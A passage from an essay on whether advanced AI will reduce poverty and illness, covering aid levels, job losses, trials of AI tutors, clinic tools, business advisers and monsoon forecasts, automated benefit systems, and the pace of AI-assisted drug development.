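One answer is that economic growth can reduce poverty without much generosity from the rich. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India escaped poverty mainly because their own economies grew, with foreign aid playing a small part. If AI made Nigeria's economy grow quickly, poor Nigerians could benefit without a donation from anyone in California. This argument is good wherever growth actually happens, but it is much weaker for places that missed out on earlier growth.

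Another answer is that people might give a larger share of their income as they grow richer, because giving up $100 hurts less on an income of $200,000 than on $50,000. For example, Amodei reports that the founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. But he also complains that many other rich people in technology now think philanthropy is useless or fraudulent.

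As the main donor countries grew richer, they gave a smaller share of their income as aid. According to OECD figures, the share fell from 0.54% of national income in 1961 to 0.33% in 2024, while income per person more than tripled. Aid still grew several times over in real terms, because total income grew by much more than the share fell.

If donors kept giving 0.33% of their income, aid would rise from its 2024 level of $212 billion to $318 billion in about 14 years with 3% annual growth, and in less than four years with 12%. That would be enough to nearly end extreme poverty at the old line if donors spent all of it on cash for the poorest, but aid also pays for things like health programs, refugees and disaster relief.

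Donors can quickly undo that kind of progress, as recent cuts show. Aid fell by about 7% in real terms in 2024, although most donor economies were growing. In 2025, the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, after cancelling more than four-fifths of its programs, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The OECD projected in mid-2025 that total aid would drop by another 9% to 17% that year. If so, aid fell by about 15% to 23% in two years. Aid would take five to seven years to grow by that much if donor economies grew by 3% a year and donors gave a constant share of their income.

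I think the reply is therefore about half right. A richer world would probably give more money to the poor because it would have more to give, but there is little reason to expect governments to give a larger share. I would give a low probability to any estimate of the losses from delay that relies on AI making donors more generous.

### Lost jobs and stagnant wages

AI could make some people poorer before it makes most people richer. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. When past machines took over particular kinds of work, people moved to other kinds. Amodei worries that AI will learn the new jobs too, and that people with less intellectual ability could end up as an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

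The size of the disruption depends on how fast AI improves. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a period up to 2030 in which AI automates mental work and displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by only a tenth of a point. Anyone who expects AI to bring much faster growth should probably also expect more displacement than this scenario predicts.

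People can also keep their jobs and still miss out on the new wealth. If an economy doubled in size while workers' share of its income fell from 52% to 26%, workers as a group would earn the same as before, and all the new income would go to the owners of machines, land and companies. Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, think AI could cut labor's share dramatically. The declines measured so far are much smaller. In the European Union, where workers get about 52% of income, a doubling of a region's AI innovation goes with a fall in workers' share of about half a percentage point at most, according to the World Bank.

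New wealth can take decades to reach workers, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century. If wages lagged for 60 years after advanced AI arrived, future generations could still benefit, but most people alive today would die before wages began to catch up. On a person-affecting view, that would wipe out much of the benefit.

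Very few extremely poor people have an employer who could replace them with software. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, mostly in farming, shops and food stalls. They would suffer indirectly, when customers in town lose their jobs or relatives stop sending money.

The people most at risk are often one or two steps above extreme poverty, and their losses can be larger than a poorer person's gains. Suppose a call-center worker in Manila lives on $15 a day, and AI cuts that to $5 but doubles a farmer's income from $3 to $6. With logarithmic utility, the worker loses 1.10 log units and the farmer gains 0.69. AI would have to double the incomes of about three such farmers to offset the losses of two such workers.

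Even that leaves out part of the harm, because losing a job hurts people beyond the loss of income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed Germans over several years in the 1980s and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. Richard Lucas and colleagues later followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that people who had been unemployed were still somewhat less satisfied on average after they found work again.

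Poor people seem to value work for its own sake too. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where there was very little paid work. Some got a simple job, some got the same money without a job, and some got neither. The job improved psychological wellbeing much more than the money did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a while without pay. If the same is true elsewhere, a basic income would replace only part of what people lose when AI automates their jobs.

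Unemployment might hurt people less if nearly everyone stopped working. Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy in places where more of their neighbors were unemployed. In Germany, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little changed except that nobody expected them to work anymore. Both findings suggest that much of the pain comes from failing to do what other people do, so it could be worst in the early years, when AI has replaced some workers but most of their neighbors still have jobs.

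## What have AI tools done for poor people so far?

People in poor countries already use AI tools much weaker than advanced AI, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. The trials show clearer gains in test scores and clinicians' decisions than in income or health. Better clinical decisions don't always make people healthier, partly because some patients would recover anyway.

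### Chatbots as tutors

In June and July 2024, the World Bank ran an after-school English program in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers kept them on task. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Of the pupils who signed up, 657 won places by lottery, and the other 671 had only their normal lessons.

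*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) found that pupils with a place in the program scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English and 0.21 higher on the school's own exam, which covered the whole year. The more widely quoted figure of 0.31 comes from a test that included questions about AI and computers. The median education trial in poorer countries raises scores by 0.10, so this is a large effect for a six-week program. The program cost $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would cost about $9.

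The result has some weaknesses. Half of the comparison group and more than a third of the pupils with places missed the final test, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. Leaving out the largest school cuts the effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The comparison group also got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from having up to 18 more hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because human tutors usually achieve little with large groups. But in a World Bank blog post, the researchers accept that they can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of the program.

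A newer trial in Sierra Leone kept lesson time the same for everyone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half their math lessons, and the rest had their usual lessons. The chatbot classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes the product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

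In both countries, pupils who were already doing well gained more. In Sierra Leone, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off families also gained more, and some of the poorest pupils had hardly used a computer before.

Chatbots can also make students learn less. In Türkiye, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some high-school students practise math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than classmates who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

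Good teaching without AI can produce big gains too. In Kenya, Guthrie Gray-Lobe and colleagues followed children who won scholarships by lottery to a chain of cheap private schools, where teachers read out detailed lesson scripts. After two years, primary pupils were about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of children who had lost the lottery. De Simone and colleagues project that a full school year of chatbot tutoring would add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations, but they assume that every extra session helps as much as earlier ones, and the program has run for only six weeks.

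De Simone and colleagues also estimate that better English would raise the pupils' future wages by 14%, making the program worth at least 160 times its cost. This is another projection, based on the link between test scores and wages in Kenya and the assumption that six weeks of tutoring at 15 still raises someone's pay at 50.

### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer with three years of training rather than a doctor. A tool called AI Consult, which Penda developed with OpenAI, checks the officers' notes as they type and warns them about possible mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch a heart defect in a baby who would otherwise have just gone home.

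Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, ran the first study of the tool. They compared the errors made by officers with and without it across 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, according to the news site iAfrica. Doctors judged the errors from the clinics' records, so these figures don't measure how the patients fared.

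A mostly different team, with three members from Penda and none from OpenAI, then ran a randomised trial to find out. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

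The officers' decisions did improve. Expert reviewers were considerably more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had AI. There are several possible reasons why this didn't lead to measurably healthier patients:

- Very few treatments failed in either group, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.
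- Penda already audits its officers' work, which leaves less to improve than in a typical rural clinic.
- Officers often didn't take the advice. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the most serious warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed only a fifth of the warnings in the sample, and they didn't follow almost a quarter of them at all.

About 4% of those serious warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The researchers found no sign that the tool had seriously harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

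Running the AI model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The tool could therefore make a visit slightly cheaper even if it doesn't make the patient healthier, although the four cents excludes the computers and the staff who maintain the system.

### Business advice that made some owners poorer

The clearest evidence about income comes from small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners in 2023 and gave half an adviser built on GPT-4 that answered questions on WhatsApp. The other half got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over two months.

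On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But according to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better, though the second estimate is less certain. The researchers had planned in advance to compare these two groups, so the difference is less likely to be a fluke.

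Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the advice. Struggling owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising, which can easily lose money. Successful owners tended to choose ideas that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

Earlier experiments, mostly on writing and customer support, found that AI helped weaker workers most. But those workers had a fixed task that the AI was usually good at. A shopkeeper who gets two dozen suggestions from an AI has to judge which ones are good, and whatever makes someone bad at this may also be part of why they are poor.

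Cash has a much better record than the adviser. The one-off grants in rural Kenya discussed earlier raised household spending by about a fifth, and families benefited without having to tell good advice from bad. But the grants cost hundreds of dollars per household. An adviser that raised incomes by even 2% could be better value if it stopped hurting the owners who were already struggling.

### Monsoon forecasts by text message

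A farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states AI forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area.

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they made the forecasts by first working out what a sensible farmer would already expect. In one region, historical averages give only a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26, but those averages include years in which the rains had already come. A farmer who can see that they haven't would put the chance at 42%, and a forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than that estimate.

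AI weather models alone couldn't reliably beat farmers' expectations more than a week ahead, so the researchers combined two of the models with a statistical model of those expectations. By a standard measure of accuracy, the combined forecast was about 15% better than the expectations one week ahead, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 the monsoon reached India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, a pause that the forecasts predicted.

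There is less evidence about what farmers gained. In phone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers may have told the government's call centers what they thought the callers wanted to hear.

A randomised comparison in the state of Odisha is more rigorous but narrower. PxD, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, describes it in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Farmers in some areas got both voice calls and text messages, while others got only texts, and PxD surveyed about 1,000 farmers in each group. Since both groups got the forecasts, the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the benefit of the forecasts themselves.

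Aitken and colleagues argue that a single season's profits would be a poor test of a forecast. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is possible may sensibly buy hardier seeds that yield less. If it then rains, she earns less than her neighbor, but the forecast still helped her avoid a serious risk. They prefer to test whether farmers change their decisions. That seems reasonable for judging a forecast, but measuring how much it reduces poverty would require data on incomes or consumption, preferably over several seasons.

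An earlier trial in Telangana, in 2022, did measure consumption, but it used a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute, not the AI system of 2025. Burlig, Jina and colleagues divided 250 villages into groups that got the forecast, insurance or neither (*Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*, 2024). According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted 22% less land, and those who learned that the rains would come sooner planted 21% more.

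Households with the forecast consumed 7% more food per person than those with neither the forecast nor insurance. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials like this one, reports that the comparison group consumed $13.22 of food per person over 30 days, so the gain is worth about 90 cents per person a month. It also estimates that the forecast improved overall wellbeing slightly more than half as much as a large irrigation scheme does, at a small fraction of the cost. If AI forecasts work as well, they could be an excellent use of aid money even though each family gains little.

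### How old the models were

Several of these trials tested AI that is now well out of date.

| Trial | AI model and release date | What improved | Effect on income or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | GPT-4, March 2023 | English scores | Not measured |
| Math lessons in Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025, then Gemini 3.0 Pro, November 2025 | Math scores | Not measured |
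| Clinics in Nairobi (Agweyu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, May 2025 version | Diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant change in treatment failures |
| Businesses in Kenya (Otis and colleagues) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Nothing on average | No detectable change in average revenue or profit |
| Monsoon forecasts in India (Aitken and colleagues) | Google's NeuralGCM, 2024, and Europe's AIFS, in regular use since 2025 | Forecast accuracy | Not measured |

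Newer models would probably give better advice, but that might help less in Nairobi, where officers often did not follow advice that was already good.

### When a computer decides who gets help

Governments also use automated systems to decide who qualifies for support and who is cheating. Michigan introduced one for unemployment benefits in 2013. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and often spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February could therefore look as if they had worked the whole time. The system sent questionnaires, many to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud.

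The state demanded the benefits back, plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 40,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Some of the people accused went bankrupt. In 2022 the state agreed to settle a lawsuit for $20 million.

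Michigan's system followed fixed rules, unlike a modern chatbot. A more capable model might have made fewer mistakes, but the accused would still have needed a person to check the evidence before the state took their money.

Similar mistakes can be more dangerous in a poorer country. Telangana, where the forecast trial took place, used software that combined government databases to find families who seemed too well off for subsidised food. Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards without warning. In 2024 Al Jazeera described a family that lost its rations because official data wrongly listed a rickshaw puller as a car owner. India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations, and officials found that at least 7.5% of the applicants they rechecked by mid-2022 were entitled to the food.

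Software can also find poor people whom a government would otherwise miss. In 2020 Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. The model helped direct the payments, though most of the benefit came from the cash itself. They calculated that it would wrongly exclude 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9–35% more than a full register of households would.

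### Who can use these tools

Few of the people in these trials were among the world's poorest. The Nigerian schools had computer labs, and Penda's clinics are private and mostly urban. The Kenyan business owners joined through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner had a college degree. The Indian forecasts probably reached more very poor people than any other tool.

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, so it reached about one person in 600 there. That share has probably grown since.

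People can benefit from AI without using it themselves, though. A clinical officer in Nairobi can get a warning about a patient who has no smartphone, and the monsoon forecasts went to ordinary phones in five regional languages. This is a good reason to build tools for clinics, schools and farm advisers, even if hardly anyone in a village has internet access.

In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Bill Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a health worker in Rwanda who visits homes and must judge, often without tests or a doctor to consult, whether a feverish child needs a clinic. AI on a phone could help her recognise danger signs and predict which medicines will run out. The foundation also wants AI to help teachers see what each pupil needs and to give farmers timely, useful advice, and it has pledged $1 billion towards this work.

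According to the report, if the market decides, companies will design AI "by and for the richest people in the world." The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) says decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits. It calls for tools that work in every language and draw on local data, and for local experts who can adapt them.

The trials partly support the warning about inequality, because the stronger pupils and businesses gained most. They are weaker evidence about someone like Ngendahayo, who has less support than Penda's officers. Good advice might therefore help her patients more, but she also has fewer tests and drugs for acting on it. The deadline of 12 to 18 months is harder to justify, because developers can still translate and adapt a model years after its release.

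The foundation's $1 billion comes to about $1.23 for each person in extreme poverty. The money could pay for a lot of trials and translations, but not for the phones, medicines and electricity that many of these tools depend on.

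## How soon could AI relieve chronic illness, pain and depression?

Tools like the one in Nairobi help clinics use treatments that already exist. Advanced AI could also invent new ones, which matters most for conditions like back pain and depression, where existing treatments often fail. But finding a drug takes about five years, and testing it in people takes about ten. So far, AI has mainly sped up the first stage.

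### From an idea to a patient

Drug researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. They look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and test them in cells and animals. Then they run three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues used data from large drug companies to estimate how long each stage takes and how many projects get through it. The last column shows what AI has changed so far.

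| Stage | Typical time (years) | Share that pass | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% | Faster |
| Choose the most promising | 1.5 | 75% | Faster |
| Turn one into a usable drug | 2 | 85% | Faster |
| Test it in animals | 1 | 69% | Little change |
| Phase I: is it safe, usually in healthy volunteers? | 1.5 | 54% | More drugs seem to pass |
| Phase II: does it seem to work in patients? | 2.5 | 34% | No clear change |
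| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 2.5 | 70% | Too early to tell |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Little change |

About 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I trials reach the market. If the earlier stages are included, roughly one project in 24 succeeds. Most of the studies reviewed in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) estimate that between 6% and 26% of drugs get from Phase I to approval.

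Human testing now takes longer than the eight years in the table. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years for 2025. It was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and the time to enroll patients in a trial rose from 14.9 months to 16.3. Companies also lose a lot of time between trials deciding what to do next and preparing for it. AI might shorten those gaps and find suitable patients sooner, but it hasn't yet made the whole process faster.

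### If discovery took one year instead of five

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and ten to test and approve, so patients get it after 15 years. If AI cuts discovery to one year but testing and approval still take ten, patients get the drug after 11 years. That is only four years sooner, even though discovery is five times as fast.

Patients might not benefit any sooner with advanced AI. If researchers started looking for this drug in 2026, they would have it on the market in 2041. Advanced AI that arrived in 2030 and started from scratch would also bring it to market in 2041. The AI would help patients only if it found something better, sped up the trials, or worked on a disease that researchers would otherwise have reached later.

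That example assumes the drug works. More realistically, researchers across a field test their best candidates at about the same time and start again if every candidate fails in Phase II. Each failed round adds the discovery time plus about four years of trials to the wait. The table shows the average wait for a drug that works.

| Chance that a round succeeds | Wait if discovery takes 5 years | Wait if discovery takes 1 year | Time saved |
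|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 24 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 25% | 42 years | 26 years | 16 years |

Faster discovery saves more time when failure is common, because researchers repeat discovery after every failed round. But raising the chance of success from 25% to 50% would save 18 years even if discovery still took five years. For a poorly understood disease, an AI that could predict which drugs would work would help patients slightly more than one that designed drugs five times as fast.

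### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He counts those five to ten years from the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratory experiments and runs as millions of copies. That is a higher bar than advanced AI, so the period might start some years after advanced AI arrives.

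His main reason is that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines, drive most of the progress. He estimates that they come about once a year and account for more than half of it. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes in general. If a shortage of talent is what limits these discoveries, AI could make them at least ten times as fast, and work on many at once. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others and cells grow at a fixed speed.

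Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to measure the benefit. He points out that mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months, and thinks a really good drug could get through in about a year. He also expects AI to cure most mental illness, probably including depression, though he says he isn't an expert on psychiatric disease. (He thinks human lifespans could double too.)

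The speed of the COVID vaccines isn't a very good guide to how soon AI could relieve chronic illness, because drugs that people take for years can need longer trials. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so testing and production took nearly all the time before its authorization in December 2020. The trials were quick because tens of thousands of people volunteered and enough of them soon caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. Someone with back pain may take a drug for decades, and some dangers show up late. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its launch, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The extra risk became clear only after about 18 months of daily use, so a one-year trial could have missed it.

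Sceptics also doubt that intelligence can make up for missing data. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though researchers had become far faster at making and screening molecules. One reason may be that laboratory results poorly predict what happens in people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* looked at 281 treatments at least ten years after their first published animal test. Half had reached a human study, but only 5% had won approval. None of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had been approved.

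Amodei accepts that data and experiments will limit AI at first, but he expects AI to develop cell and animal models, and perhaps simulations, that predict human results much better. That would address the main cause of failure. Scannell's later work supports him on this point. It found that making a model slightly better at predicting human results can help as much as screening ten times as many molecules. Nobody knows whether an AI could build such models for back pain or depression without first running many slow studies in people.

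### How far AI-designed drugs have got

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing progressively harder. AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. Discovery took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), puts the usual time for early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years, which would make the time saving smaller.

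In a Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* also reports. But each group had only about 18 people, so some of the improvement could be luck.

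Insilico started a Phase III trial in July 2026, in which 320 patients are due to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If enrollment takes the usual 16 months, the last patients will finish in late 2028, and the drug could reach the market around 2030, about nine years after its first trial in people.

The two trials in patients together need only 64 weeks of treatment. Finding patients, analysing results and arranging the next trial take up most of the nine years. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that testing could be much faster. But even a very clever AI would need hospitals to find hundreds of willing patients with a rare disease.

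Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Schrödinger, a company that makes software for designing molecules, discovered the drug with Nimbus Therapeutics, and Takeda acquired it in 2023. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it by mid-March 2027. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on an existing drug, deucravacitinib.

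That is a big improvement for people with psoriasis. But deucravacitinib blocks the same protein, so the software found a better molecule for a known target. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* calls the design "AI-driven", but Schrödinger's methods rely heavily on simulating physics. People may therefore disagree about whether it counts as an AI-designed drug.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed or stalled. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, seemed safe in Phase I, but its developers dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited benefits and that BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed.

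Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with Phase I results passed, but only four of the ten with Phase II results did. With only ten drugs, the true Phase II pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Newer figures in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) show a similar pattern. At small companies, 75% of AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies, but they did no better in Phase II. Too few have finished Phase III to judge how they do there.

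This is probably because Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with good drug properties but can't yet identify which targets matter. The Phase I results may also overstate AI's ability. Bender and colleagues argue that most of these projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

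If the Phase I pass rate rose from 54% to 87% and the pass rates at other stages stayed the same, 19% of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 12%. If AI also doubled the Phase II pass rate, 38% would reach the market.

### Pain

Drugs for chronic pain fail more often than most drugs. Only 0.7% of new pain drugs get from Phase I to approval, compared with 6.5% of novel drugs for all diseases, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO, 2023), an industry group that was calling for more investment in the field. MedLink's *New drugs with high abuse potential more likely to be approved* reports another study, which found a success rate of 4.7% for pain drugs with low potential for abuse and 27.8% for those with high potential. So the pain drugs most likely to succeed are often the ones that doctors would least like to prescribe for years.

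Companies have responded by testing fewer pain drugs. BIO's *The State of Innovation in Pain and Addiction* counted 124 pain programs in trials, down from 220 five years earlier, and only 26 involved a novel molecule with a new target. AI could make it cheaper to try unusual ideas, but someone would still have to pay for the trials.

Suzetrigine, a painkiller the FDA approved in January 2025, shows that progress is possible without advanced AI but can be slow. It blocks a channel that pain nerves use to send signals, so it doesn't carry the risk of addiction that opioids do. Scientists in London described the channel in 1996, 29 years before the approval. In trials on pain after surgery, suzetrigine worked better than a placebo but no better than a common opioid combination. In a trial for sciatica, a kind of chronic nerve pain, pain fell by about two points out of ten with both suzetrigine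 and the placebo.

Large placebo effects make chronic pain hard to study, and AI can't easily remove these effects. Because of them, a short trial can show that a drug works only if it works very well.

Software has had some success in treating chronic pain without a new drug. In a 2022 study, John Piette and colleagues tested a system that decided each week how much help a patient with chronic back pain needed from a therapist. The system, which was much simpler than a modern chatbot, chose between a long phone call, a short one and an automated message. Among 278 US veterans, those in the AI program did at least as well as those who got the standard ten long calls, and the program used less than half as much therapist time. After six months, 37% of the AI group had a meaningful improvement in how well they could function, compared with 19% of the others.

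### Diabetes and obesity

GLP-1 drugs, the biggest recent advance in treating metabolic disease, were also developed without advanced AI. They imitate a gut hormone that controls blood sugar and appetite. Researchers showed in 1987 that the hormone makes people release more insulin, and the first drug, based on a substance in a lizard's venom, won US approval in 2005. Semaglutide, a later drug of this type, reduced people's weight by about 15% over 68 weeks in a large trial, compared with 2% for a placebo.

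Semaglutide can also relieve pain. In 2024, Henning Bliddal and colleagues reported a trial of 407 people with obesity and painful knee arthritis. On a scale from 0 to 100, pain fell by 42 points with semaglutide and by 28 with a placebo. Researchers had studied the hormone that semaglutide mimics for decades before anyone ran this trial, which supports Amodei's point that people often overlook uses for what they already know. But testing the idea still took more than a year of treatment.

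An AI-led health coaching program did about as well as a human-led one in a trial by Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues. They randomly assigned 368 American adults with prediabetes to one of the two programs. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had met the targets for weight, exercise or blood sugar. Replacing coaches with software could let many more people take part, though about two-thirds of the people in each program missed the targets.

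### Depression and therapy by chatbot

AI may be able to help with depression soonest, because a chatbot can offer therapy without years of drug development. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations written by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 American adults four weeks with Therabot and put another 104 on a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

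After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among people with Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Anxiety scores had fallen by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 points on the waiting list. The gaps were still there a month later. Participants used the chatbot for about six hours on average and said they trusted it about as much as patients trust a human therapist.

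A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. The trial was also short, and staff watched the conversations so they could step in if someone seemed suicidal or the chatbot gave bad advice. Without that supervision, a chatbot would be cheaper but probably more dangerous. OpenAI already faces lawsuits from families who blame ChatGPT for relatives' suicides.

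A human therapist may still be better. In 2025, Spytska reported a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine. Anxiety fell by about a third in those who used a chatbot and by nearly half in those who saw a therapist. The smaller improvement could still be very valuable to someone who can't see a therapist.

AI has achieved less with antidepressants. An antidepressant that fails for one person may help another, so Alto Neuroscience uses machine learning and tests of brain function to match patients to drugs. In October 2024, the company announced that its most advanced drug had done no better than a placebo in the patients it was supposed to help.

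### How long medicines take to reach poor countries

Most people with chronic illness live outside rich countries, and a new drug may take decades to reach them. This delay, called the diffusion lag, is the time from a technology's first use until it reaches most of the people who could benefit.

In 1996, doctors in rich countries began giving people with HIV an effective combination of drugs, which cost more than $10,000 per person a year. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were getting it, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Then Indian companies made much cheaper copies and foreign donors paid for them. According to the United Nations, the share of people with HIV worldwide who were on treatment first passed half in 2016, about 20 years after treatment began in rich countries.

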